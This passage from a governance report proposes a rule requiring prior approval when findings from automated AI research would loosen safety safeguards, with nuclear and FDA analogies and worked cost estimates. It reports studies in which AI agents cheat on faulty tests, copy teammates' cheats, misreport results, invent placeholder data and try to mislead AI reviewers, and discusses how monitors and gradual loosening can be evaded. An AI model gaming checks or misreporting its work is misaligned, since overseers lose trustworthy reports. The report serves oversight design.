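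The fixed limits also prevent a series of small reductions from adding up. Each version has to catch at least 94 percent of strokes, however many times the maker retrains the program, whereas a reactor owner can use up margin gradually. But the tests don't protect against declines they don't measure. If the plan in this example set limits only for the average patient, a new version could pass while becoming worse at reading scans from older machines.

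A change falls outside the plan if the maker didn't list it or if the new version fails a test. Using the stroke program to look for tumors would also fall outside the plan, because that would be a new purpose. The maker then has to decide whether the change needs a new application, as it would without a plan. The maker generally needs FDA's agreement to change the plan itself, so it can't lower the 94 percent limit on its own after a disappointing result.

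The FDA also generally doesn't require a new application for a medical software change made only to strengthen a device's cybersecurity, if the change has no other effect on the device.

A plan of this kind would be harder to write for a general-purpose model. The stroke program does one job, and its makers can count its mistakes. The safeguards on a general-purpose model have to work for millions of different requests, including some from people trying to defeat them, so a fixed set of tests could miss a serious weakness.

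The table compares the main rules. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it uses the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Rule | Does direction matter? | Timing | Who approves the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not in the text | Developer publishes the change within 30 days | The developer |
| EU code, safety framework | No | Developer tells the AI Office within five business days | The developer |
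| EU code, individual models | Yes, if a change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | New assessment before release | The developer |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | New assessment of the modified system | The provider or an outside assessor |
| Anthropic, written policy | No | Published by the day it takes effect | The board |
| Anthropic, safeguards in use | Yes, but mostly as an aim | Usually reported in a later Risk Report | The company |
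| OpenAI | Yes, with conditions for lowering safeguards | Public acknowledgment | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind | No | Review before general release, for models at a dangerous level of capability | A corporate governance body |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, where the plan sets limits on performance | Plan agreed in advance | FDA for the plan, the maker for each change |

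## Applying the rule to findings from automated AI research

Most proposals for controlling the changes that come out of automated AI research treat all changes alike or sort them by size. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) comes closest to a working rule. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a developer trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. The audits would cover only a sample of the work, and would treat work that strengthens a safeguard the same as work that weakens one.

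*SAGE* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which any material change to an AI system cancels its approval until the system passes a new evaluation and the security and safety approvers sign again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests running a few targeted tests after a minor change to a robot, and perhaps re-evaluating the whole system after a change to its core behavior. This resembles the FDA's grading of manufacturing changes.

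*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closer to a directional standard. Navaie calls the burden of proof for safety claims "sharply asymmetric" because some failures would be irreversible, and argues that a claim needs stronger evidence the more harm it would cause if wrong. The norms mainly cover how to document and check research, not how to approve changes. Outside checks seem rare. In a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim.

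Existing AI laws mostly let developers change safeguards first and publish the change later. The EU's rules for high-risk systems seem to take some account of whether a change increases or reduces safety. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new risk controls among the changes that companies must document under these rules, separately from the changes that require a new assessment.

The rule below is original to this report. It adapts the nuclear criteria and borrows from the rules for drug labels, bank models and clinical trials where those fit better.

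### Controlling what people do with a finding

When an agent reports that a safeguard does nothing, the report doesn't change how well the safeguard works. Safety can fall only if somebody switches the safeguard off because of the report. The rule should therefore apply to decisions to change safeguards, and leave people free to investigate whether safeguards work. The nuclear rule similarly distinguishes between trying out a new calculation and relying on it. If developers needed permission to test a filter, they would probably test it less and find fewer of its weaknesses.

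Some experiments are themselves changes, though. According to the eCFR, the nuclear rule also covers tests that would use a plant's equipment outside the bounds of its design or in a way that conflicts with the safety report. An AI experiment that gives agents access to the internet or turns off a real monitor should likewise count as a change, even if it lasts only an afternoon.

Information can also do more direct harm when agents read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, the rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

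Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. This is a problem for act-then-report, which relies on people being able to undo a mistake later.

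Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six others. In networks where the honest agents gave no warning, the share who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after the same three rounds.

The problems were artificial, and most of the 20,111 agents in the study used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even so, a developer should probably keep rejected findings out of the files its agents work from, although Vaid didn't test whether this would help.

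### The parts of the rule

The baseline would be a dated list of the developer's safeguards, with the harm each one is meant to prevent, the limit it has to meet and the evidence that it does. One entry might be that a filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous chemistry requests in a standard test. The entry would also include the most capable model on which the developer has tested the filter, because evidence from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. The list should include safeguards inside the company, such as monitoring of research agents.

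A change would be any act that adds, removes or alters a safeguard, how people or agents operate it, or the evidence that it works. Switching a monitor off for an hour would count, as would deciding not to repair a broken one.

The direction test would decide which changes need prior approval. This table adapts the eight nuclear criteria:

| What the nuclear criteria cover | Prior approval if the change would |
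|---|---|
| More frequent accidents and malfunctions (i, ii) | Make a known kind of harm, or the failure of a safeguard, more than minimally more likely |
| Worse consequences (iii, iv) | Make that harm or failure more than minimally worse, for example by delaying its discovery |
| New types of accident and malfunction (v, vi) | Make possible a kind of harm or failure that the baseline doesn't cover |
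| Limits for the barriers around radioactive material (vii) | Break or alter a limit in the baseline |
| Methods of analysis (viii) | Rely on a new test or measure that makes the system look safer, unless reviewers have already approved it for that use |

Reviewers would apply each criterion separately, so a better filter couldn't make up for weaker monitoring. They would also count a loss of independence as loosening, following NEI's guidance on backup equipment. Suppose two monitors built on different companies' models check the same agents. If the developer replaced one with a copy of the other, it would still have two monitors, but they would probably miss the same things.

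A change would need approval if its effect were in doubt. This follows the EU's bank rules rather than NEI's guidance, because AI developers have far less experience than reactor owners with how their safeguards fail.

Changes that tighten safety could take effect at once, but only with some evidence behind them. Agents can propose new precautions faster than people can evaluate them, and each one might slow a system down or make it refuse harmless requests. A standard based on FDA's conditions for adding a warning would require new evidence of a risk and a reasonable case that the change would reduce it. The change also shouldn't push any other safeguard below its limit. The standard could be lower for urgent dangers, as it is in clinical trials, so that an engineer who sees an agent deleting files can stop it before investigating the cause.

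A tightening change could also have an end date, after which the system would return to the approved baseline without needing approval. Developers would then have less reason to avoid trying a precaution that might turn out to be useless.

The developer would record every change it made because of a finding, along with the class it chose, its reasons, and the code and logs behind the finding. The record should include changes that screening exempts, which nuclear owners' reports leave out. A precaution used in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) would help. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before running an experiment. The system then froze the text, so the agent couldn't rewrite its explanation to fit the result, and another AI checked that the description matched the code.

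Finally, people would check a random sample of the changes that the developer had classed as tightening or neutral, because any misclassified loosening change would be among them. The sample sizes that Bodkin and colleagues calculate for their audits apply here too. If a quarter of the items are faulty, 17 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one, and if 5% are faulty, the same chance takes 90 checks.

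The people doing the checks also have to stay skilled at checking. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that better automated checking lowers the return to human skill in checking research. Each audit could therefore provide less protection even if the number of audits stayed the same.

### Sorting five findings

In this invented example, agents at an AI company produce five findings in one week, and someone proposes acting on each one.

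| Finding | Class | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A misuse filter is unnecessary for some requests | Loosening | Get approval before switching it off for them |
| A new test of dangerous capabilities gives lower scores | Method change that makes the model look safer | Get approval before relying on the test |
| Monitoring could sample half as many agent sessions | Loosening | Get approval before sampling less |
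| Extra training would make the model refuse more dangerous requests | Tightening, if the other safeguards hold up | Make the change, then report it |
| A new method trains models faster | No safeguard changes, but new kinds of harm are possible | Get approval before training a model more capable than the baseline covers |

The finding about the filter rests on 20,000 requests for help with code, none of them dangerous. The true rate of dangerous requests could still be as high as 1 in 6,700 (at 95% confidence). If users send a million such requests a day, as many as 150 could be dangerous. The rate might also rise once people learned that the filter ignored requests about code. A reviewer should consider both risks before anyone changes the filter.

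The new test of dangerous capabilities looks like good news. Suppose the developer has to strengthen its security when a model scores 50%, and its latest model scores 45% on the old test and 30% on the new one. The model is no safer than before, but the developer now has more room before it has to act, so adopting the test is a loosening change. If the new test gave 48%, the result would be "conservative" in the nuclear sense, and the developer could adopt the test at once. (This assumes that 50% means the same thing on both tests. If it doesn't, the developer is also altering a limit, which needs approval anyway.)

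The lower score on the new test might mean that it excludes more lucky guesses, or that a broken tool kept the model from answering. So a reviewer would want both tests run on the same models, including older ones whose abilities are well known.

The finding about monitoring could be true and still mislead people. Suppose a monitor reads a random 20% of agents' sessions, and the agents report that reading 10% would reveal nearly all the same kinds of problem. If a problem occurs in 30 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once falls only from 99.9% to 96%. But if it occurs in a single session, the chance falls from 20% to 10%. A rare problem can be very serious, so this is more than a minimal loosening. If the developer also planned to pick the riskiest sessions instead of random ones, reviewers could consider both changes together, as NEI allows for linked changes.

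Agents are already fairly good at the kind of work that the refusal training required. Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods to reduce ten problems in AI models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, a model trained with the agents' best method did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. But reducing one problem can make another worse, so in a later experiment the agents had to work on all ten together. The researchers rejected any method that made one of the problems significantly worse or led the model to refuse more harmless requests.

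The developer should have to make the same checks before adopting the refusal training without approval. If the training made the model both refuse dangerous requests and hide its uncertainty more often, the change would be partly loosening and need approval.

The faster training method is the hardest to classify. It doesn't change the filters, the tests or the monitoring, so it would count as neutral under a simple test of whether a change increases or reduces safety. But a developer could use it to train a much more capable model, and nobody would know whether the existing safeguards worked on that model. The criterion that requires approval for changes that could create new kinds of accident covers this case. A broad reading of that criterion, though, would require approval for nearly all AI research, since almost any improvement might contribute to new abilities.

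NEI narrows the nuclear criterion by considering how likely the new accident is. For AI research, the baseline could set the boundary. Agents could develop the method and try it on small models without approval, but the developer would need approval before using it to train a model more capable than any on which it had tested its safeguards. Nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly, so the developer would have to leave a margin below that level. Some methods would need approval sooner, such as one that led models to stop writing down their reasoning, because a monitor that reads the reasoning would no longer work.

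### Starting without an agreed baseline

A nuclear plant's baseline is a safety report that the NRC has reviewed. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which differ in terminology and level of detail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all.

The rule requires less than a full safety case, however. To judge whether a change raises or lowers safety, a reviewer only has to know what safeguards exist now and how well they work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for this kind of argument, which compares a new version of a system with the previous one. A developer could therefore start applying the rule with whatever safeguards it has today.

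A developer with poor safeguards could follow the rule for years, because the rule keeps safeguards from getting worse but doesn't require them to be good. Something else, such as a law or an outside assessment, would have to set the starting point.

The entries in the baseline also have to be specific enough to compare. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, used AI models to help sort 710 entries about commitments. It counted 249 as disputed and had a model code those again. The disputes may not all have been about whether a commitment had become weaker, but they suggest that even comparing two texts takes judgment. Numerical limits would make the comparison easier where developers can write them.

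### When nobody can tell the direction

Requiring approval in doubtful cases works for single changes as long as there aren't too many doubtful ones. If most findings were doubtful, most would need approval, which would create the backlog the rule was meant to avoid.

The rule also doesn't help when no single finding causes a developer to relax its precautions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Every paper could be sound, but if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem, and the developer could relax its precautions too far. A reviewer should therefore see all the evidence for a change that relaxes precautions at once, with a list of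 the assumptions that the findings share. Even this may not be enough, because Bowkis and colleagues expect some shared weaknesses to remain unknown.

They also worry about agents inventing their own measures of safety, because a flaw in a measure would carry over into all later research that tried to improve the score. The criterion for new methods gives some protection if the new measure can be compared with an older one. If the agents are measuring something for the first time, reviewers have no earlier result for comparison, so they can't tell whether the new measure makes the system look safer than it is.

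This part of the objection has no good reply yet. Human experts could examine each new measure before anyone relied on it, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment is unreliable on questions like these.

### When AI classifies its own findings

Letting agents classify their own findings is risky, because their accounts of their own work can be badly wrong. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, then compared the papers with the code and output behind them. The reported results didn't match the output in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code.

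*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours. Volunteers who could see the code and logs reviewed 140 of them and reported integrity problems in 39 (28%). Their checklist included made-up citations and unverifiable results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) reports that when an experiment fails to run, some agents invent placeholder data and present it as a result.

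Those papers came from models that are no longer the newest, and the problem can be much smaller under close supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent re-ran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. The researchers detected the cheating with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and results, so they may have missed cheating that left no trace in either.

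The best approach is to let AI make a classification stricter but rarely looser. An AI screener that hadn't worked on the finding could send anything to a human reviewer, but could exempt a finding only if it fell into a narrow written category, such as corrections to a chart's labels. Better records would make screening easier. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that systems that link each claim to its evidence as they work produce more verifiable papers than systems that reconstruct the links afterwards.

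The exempt categories might widen over time. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* describes how Meta began to automate its risk reviews of product changes. The company said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but internal documents showed that it was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. To notice whether the exempt categories were widening, people would have to check a random sample of the exemptions.

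### Splitting one loosening change into many

A team could avoid approval by loosening a safeguard in small steps. It could also do this unintentionally, because agents that keep looking for ways to save computing power will find many small savings. The nuclear rule is weak against this because it compares each change with the safeguard as the previous change left it.

Under a better rule, developers would measure every change from the last baseline a reviewer approved. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and the developer may lower this by up to one percentage point without approval. If the developer measured each change from the one before, ten reductions of 0.9 points would bring the filter down to 86% without any approval. If the developer measured from the approved baseline, the second change would need approval because the total drop would be 1.8 points. FDA's change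 control plans for AI devices can set fixed limits for the same purpose.

Measurement error weakens this defense. In a test with 1,000 dangerous requests, a filter that really blocks 95% could easily score from 93.6% to 96.4%. The developer could therefore miss a drop of 0.9 points, or repeat the test until it got the score it wanted. A larger test would help, and so would deciding in advance how many times to run it.

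Small changes that affect different safeguards are harder to add up. A slightly weaker filter, a little less monitoring and a slower response to alarms might each stay within its allowance. Combining them into one figure would take something like a nuclear plant's risk model, and AI developers have much less data for building one. In practice, people can review all the safeguards together at intervals, as chemical plants do at least every five years. An AI developer would have to review them far more often, and the reviewers could still overlook how the small changes interact.

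### Errors that AI reviewers share

Developers will probably rely on AI reviewers for the findings that people don't have time to check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on copies of 30 recent papers with 357 inserted errors. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and a different one found 81% of those in the machine learning papers. Two small models trained for reviewing found almost none. Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%, so false alarms would be a smaller problem than missed errors.

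AI reviewers can do much better when they look for one particular thing. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer missed only 1 cheat in 172. But a reviewer of research has to look for many kinds of error, including kinds that nobody has listed.

Using several different reviewers helps catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI systems caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

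But the systems' mistakes were far from independent. If they had been, the chance that all eleven would miss a particular error would have been less than 1 in 6,000, but they all missed seven out of 100. This is partly because several of the systems were versions of the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites similar evidence from software testing, where errors in checks written by AI were more tightly clustered than human errors.

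The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had, for example, deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Omissions are a particular danger for this rule. An agent that tests a weaker safeguard twenty times and reports only the best result has also left something out, much as one agent did in Epoch AI's test.

Reviewers need to see the records of the work as well as the report. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study of hidden flaws in AI-written research, in which audits based on the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, while audits that also used the records were right 81.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when AI reviewers could see the code and logs. Those reviewers gave each agent's papers an average score 0.4 to 0.9 points lower, on a ten-point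 scale, than a different AI reviewer that saw only the papers.

A developer could therefore use AI reviewers from several companies, give them all the code and logs, and ask people to focus on what a report might have left out. This should reduce missed errors but doesn't show which ones remain. A person should still approve each loosening change, even if every AI reviewer agrees.

### Enforcing the rule without an outside regulator

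An AI developer that adopted this rule voluntarily would have no regulator like the NRC or FDA to refuse a change. It would approve its own changes and could loosen the rule at any time.

It could make this harder by giving the decisions to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on releasing models, and by letting outsiders inspect the record. Bodkin and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding auditors with meaningful access inside the companies. Such auditors could reclassify a sample of changes and report how often they disagreed with the developer.

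Publishing changes also lets outsiders object quickly. Nine days after Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025, Greenblatt (2025) accused the company in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". But Anthropic had already released a model under the relaxed standard by then.

These measures make bad decisions more visible, and fear of embarrassment may prevent some, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to stop one. A developer that drops a promise to pause because its competitors might not pause could drop a promise to wait for approval for the same reason.

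## Reviewer time and missed errors in a worked example

If a developer requires people to approve every loosening change, the reviews take time and delay the changes. Whether approval is worth the time and delay depends on how much harm it prevents.

### When prior approval pays

Prior approval is better than act-then-report when

p × r × H > c + d × V.

The left side is the harm that approval prevents on average, where p is the chance that the change is harmful, r is the share of harmful changes that review catches, and H is the harm that a harmful change would do before anyone reversed it. The right side is the cost of approval, where c is the cost of the review, d is the delay in days, and V is the daily benefit of the change.

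The dollar amounts below are invented. Suppose agents report that a monitor could read half as many sessions, saving $500 a day. The change has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it will probably go unnoticed for months and do $1 million of harm. A review costs $400, takes three days and catches 80% of bad changes. Requiring approval therefore prevents $80,000 of harm on average (0.1 × 0.8 × $1 million) and costs $1,900 ($400 for the review plus $1,500 in delayed savings), so it is clearly worthwhile.

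Now suppose engineers want to add a check on the agents' work that would prevent $2,000 of harm a day. The chance of a mistake is again 10%, but people would notice within days if the check blocked useful work, so H is only $5,000. Approval would prevent $400 of harm and cost $6,400, so the engineers should add the check and report it afterwards. The two answers differ because loosening changes usually have a larger H and a smaller V.

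A developer can also calculate the value of p below which approval is not worthwhile. For the monitoring change, it is about 0.24%, or 1 in 420. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar threshold for checking AI-written drafts. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but takes up ten hours if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective.

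Developers will rarely know p, but guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, counting the effect of missed defects, compared with about 7 minutes for the opposite mistake.

### When the answer reverses

Requiring approval for a loosening change can cost more than the harm it prevents if waiting is very expensive. If a faulty filter were blocking urgent work worth $100,000 a day, a three-day review would cost $300,400 and prevent $80,000 of harm in the example. A six-hour review would cost $25,400, so the developer should speed up the review instead of skipping it.

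Approval also costs more than it saves when a bad change would do little harm before someone reversed it. For the monitoring change, the break-even harm is $23,750. Turning off a duplicate log for an hour would probably do less harm than that.

A tightening change needs approval if it could do serious damage before anyone reversed it, as the zirconium plates did at Fermi 1. If the new check had a 5% chance of doing $1 million of damage, approval would prevent $40,000 of harm on average, well above its $6,400 cost.

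Reviewer time matters only if act-then-report would avoid the review. FDA reviews warnings whether companies add them before or after approval, so c is the same either way and only the delay counts against requiring prior approval.

The formula leaves out the chance that reviewers refuse a good change. If they wrongly refused 5% of good changes like the one to the monitor, each worth $500 a day for a year, the average cost of approval would rise by about $8,200, but approval would still save more than it costs.

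The example also leaves out the developer's option to ignore the finding, because it compares seeking approval only with acting at once. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) works out when a reader should check AI-written research, trust it or ignore it. Checking is better than ignoring only if the value of a correct result times the chance that it is correct is at least the cost of the check. If a finding that supports loosening a safeguard would save $300 in total and a review costs $400, the developer should leave the safeguard as it is.

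### A week of 1,000 findings

Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings in a week. This number is invented but plausible, since the agents in Maier's experiment averaged 78 studies a week and would reach it with about 13 findings per study.

Suppose also that 5% of the findings, or 50, would loosen a safeguard if someone acted on them. A classifier (a program that sorts the findings) flags 90% of these and 10% of the rest, so people review 45 + 95 = 140 findings. At four hours each, the reviews take 560 hours, or one 40-hour week for 14 people. Reviewing all 1,000 findings would take 4,000 hours, or the same week for 100 people.

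If 10% of the loosening findings are wrong, there are five wrong ones a week. The classifier flags 4.5 of them on average, and reviewers who catch 80% stop 3.6:

| Approach | Hours a week | Wrong loosening findings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 5.0 |
| Review flagged findings | 560 | 1.4 |
| Review everything | 4,000 | 1.0 |

Reviewing the flagged findings takes about 156 hours for each wrong loosening finding stopped. Reviewing the other 860 findings as well would take 8,600 hours for each additional one stopped, so the developer would do better to spend more time on the flagged findings. If doubling the time per review raised the catch rate to 90%, reviewing the flagged findings would take 1,120 hours and 0.95 wrong findings would pass, slightly fewer than if people reviewed everything at the normal pace.

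Still, 1.4 a week is about 73 a year, and any of them could be serious. The calculation also leaves out errors in the tightening and neutral findings, some of which a full review would catch.

If the developer had only ten reviewers, they could finish 100 reviews a week, and the backlog would grow by 40 a week. After ten weeks, a new finding would wait four weeks. This is tolerable for the monitoring change, since the safeguard stays on and a 28-day wait costs only $14,000. But about two-thirds of the findings in the queue would not loosen a safeguard. A protective check that the classifier had flagged by mistake would wait just as long, at a cost of $56,000. Someone should therefore look briefly at each flagged finding when it arrives and release the ones that are obviously protective.

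### How realistic the assumptions are

The share of loosening findings and the classifier's two rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them. The evidence on review times and catch rates is better, and most of it comes from academic peer review.

Four hours is within the range of estimates for reviewing a paper. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) cites surveys in which reviewers reported spending 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. But people tend to overestimate how much they work, and *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that a trial at the British Medical Journal found averages of just under two hours. At the high end, Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days for each of their agents' 53 potential papers and experimental programs, and think even that may be too little. At three eight-hour days each, the 140 reviews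 would take 3,360 hours.

The 80% catch rate looks optimistic. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 errors per paper, or about 30%. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another trial in which 68% of reviewers didn't notice that a paper's results failed to support its conclusions. A developer's reviewers would have to notice similar problems. If they caught only 30% of the wrong findings, about 3.7 would pass each week, and reviewing everything would reduce this only to 3.5.

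Training doesn't seem to help much, but better tools might. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test, working alone, found a larger share of planted errors than these human reviewers did. *FactReview* (2026) tested master's and PhD students reviewing papers with and without an AI tool that checks a paper's claims against the literature and its code. Without the tool, they took 95.6 minutes per paper and found 5.6 known problems. With it, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. The list of known problems was based partly on claims extracted by the tool's own software, which may have favored the tool. If a developer's reviewers cut their time by the same proportion, the 140 reviews would take about 145 hours.

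The example may also be too optimistic in assuming that the classifier lets people skip 86% of the findings. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates how much AI output people in a regulated firm must review to keep errors within a set limit. They must review all of it if the AI tool doesn't indicate its confidence, and 49% if it cites sources and states its confidence. Judging whether a finding would loosen a safeguard is a different task, but if people had to review 49% of the findings here, the review would take 1,960 hours a week.

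The share of wrong findings could be much higher than 10%. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a project in which experts graded 200 AI-generated solutions to open mathematical problems and found only 63 correct. If loosening findings were wrong that often, nearly ten wrong ones would pass each week. The problems were unusually hard, though, and newer models may do better.

### Which assumptions matter most

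This table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Reviews | Hours | Wrong loosening findings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 560 | 1.4 |
| Classifier flags 70% of loosening findings | 130 | 520 | 2.2 |
| Classifier flags 99% of loosening findings | 145 | 578 | 1.0 |
| Classifier flags 5% of other findings | 93 | 370 | 1.4 |
| Classifier flags 30% of other findings | 330 | 1,320 | 1.4 |
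| 1% of findings are loosening | 108 | 432 | 0.3 |
| 20% of findings are loosening | 260 | 1,040 | 5.6 |

The reviewers' workload depends mostly on how many non-loosening findings the classifier flags by mistake, because there are so many non-loosening findings. The number of wrong findings that pass depends mostly on the number of loosening findings. In the original example, 28% of wrong loosening findings get through (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), so four times as many loosening findings means four times as many missed errors. A developer could reduce the number of loosening findings by not asking agents to look for savings in its safeguards.

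In practice, a classifier that misses fewer loosening findings will usually flag more of the other findings. Suppose it flagged 99% of the loosening findings and 30% of the rest. The reviews would then take 1,338 hours, and stopping each additional wrong finding would take about 2,160 hours.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses a similar trade-off in screening AI-generated solutions to scientific problems. It limits the share of valid solutions that the screener may wrongly reject, then tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible. This suits a search for rare discoveries, where losing a good solution is the worse mistake. For safeguards, the worse mistake is missing a loosening finding, so a developer should limit how often that happens and then minimize the number of reviews.

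### When the work grows faster than the number of reviewers

Academic conferences already have this problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits, because AI has made papers much easier to produce. STOC limited each author to five papers and required a video explaining each one. Its list of submissions for 2027 still has 1,665 papers.

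STOC's program committee has 99 members and 13 weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. If each paper got three six-hour reviews, 1,665 papers would take about 30,000 hours, or 23 hours a week for each member. At the same rate, 800 papers would take each member 11 hours a week. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but their time is limited too. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

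Conferences can't be sure that people do the reviewing either. In 2026, 17,310 people wrote 90,822 reviews for ICML, another machine learning conference, which banned reviewers from using AI on some papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that a program for detecting AI-written text classed only about half of a sample of reviews of those papers as human-written. The program makes mistakes, but a developer that relies on human approval should check that its reviewers are doing the work themselves.

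### What a clean audit can show

In the example, people never look at the 860 findings a week that the classifier doesn't flag, and five of these are loosening. To estimate how many loosening findings the classifier misses, the developer could check a random sample. Suppose people check 300 of the 11,180 findings left unflagged over 13 weeks and find no loosening ones.

If an audit of 300 unflagged findings finds no loosening ones, the true rate could still be about 1%, as with a clean sample of 300 reactor screenings. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if a sample of n has no loosening findings, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. A 1% rate would mean about 110 missed loosening findings in 13 weeks, while the example assumes 65. The audit therefore couldn't distinguish a classifier that catches 90% of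 loosening findings from one that catches 84%.

A single loosening finding in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To reduce the limit to 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 findings and find that none were loosening. At four hours each, this would take 12,000 hours, although deciding whether a finding is loosening should be quicker than deciding whether it is right.

Whether a clean sample of 300 is enough depends on how much harm a bad change could do. If at most 1% of the unflagged findings are loosening and 10% of those are wrong, at most 0.1% are wrong loosening findings. This is below the 0.24% at which requiring approval for the monitoring change becomes worth its cost, so the developer could reasonably leave the unflagged findings unreviewed. If a bad change could do $10 million of harm instead of $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.024%, and the developer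 would need a clean sample of about 1,260.
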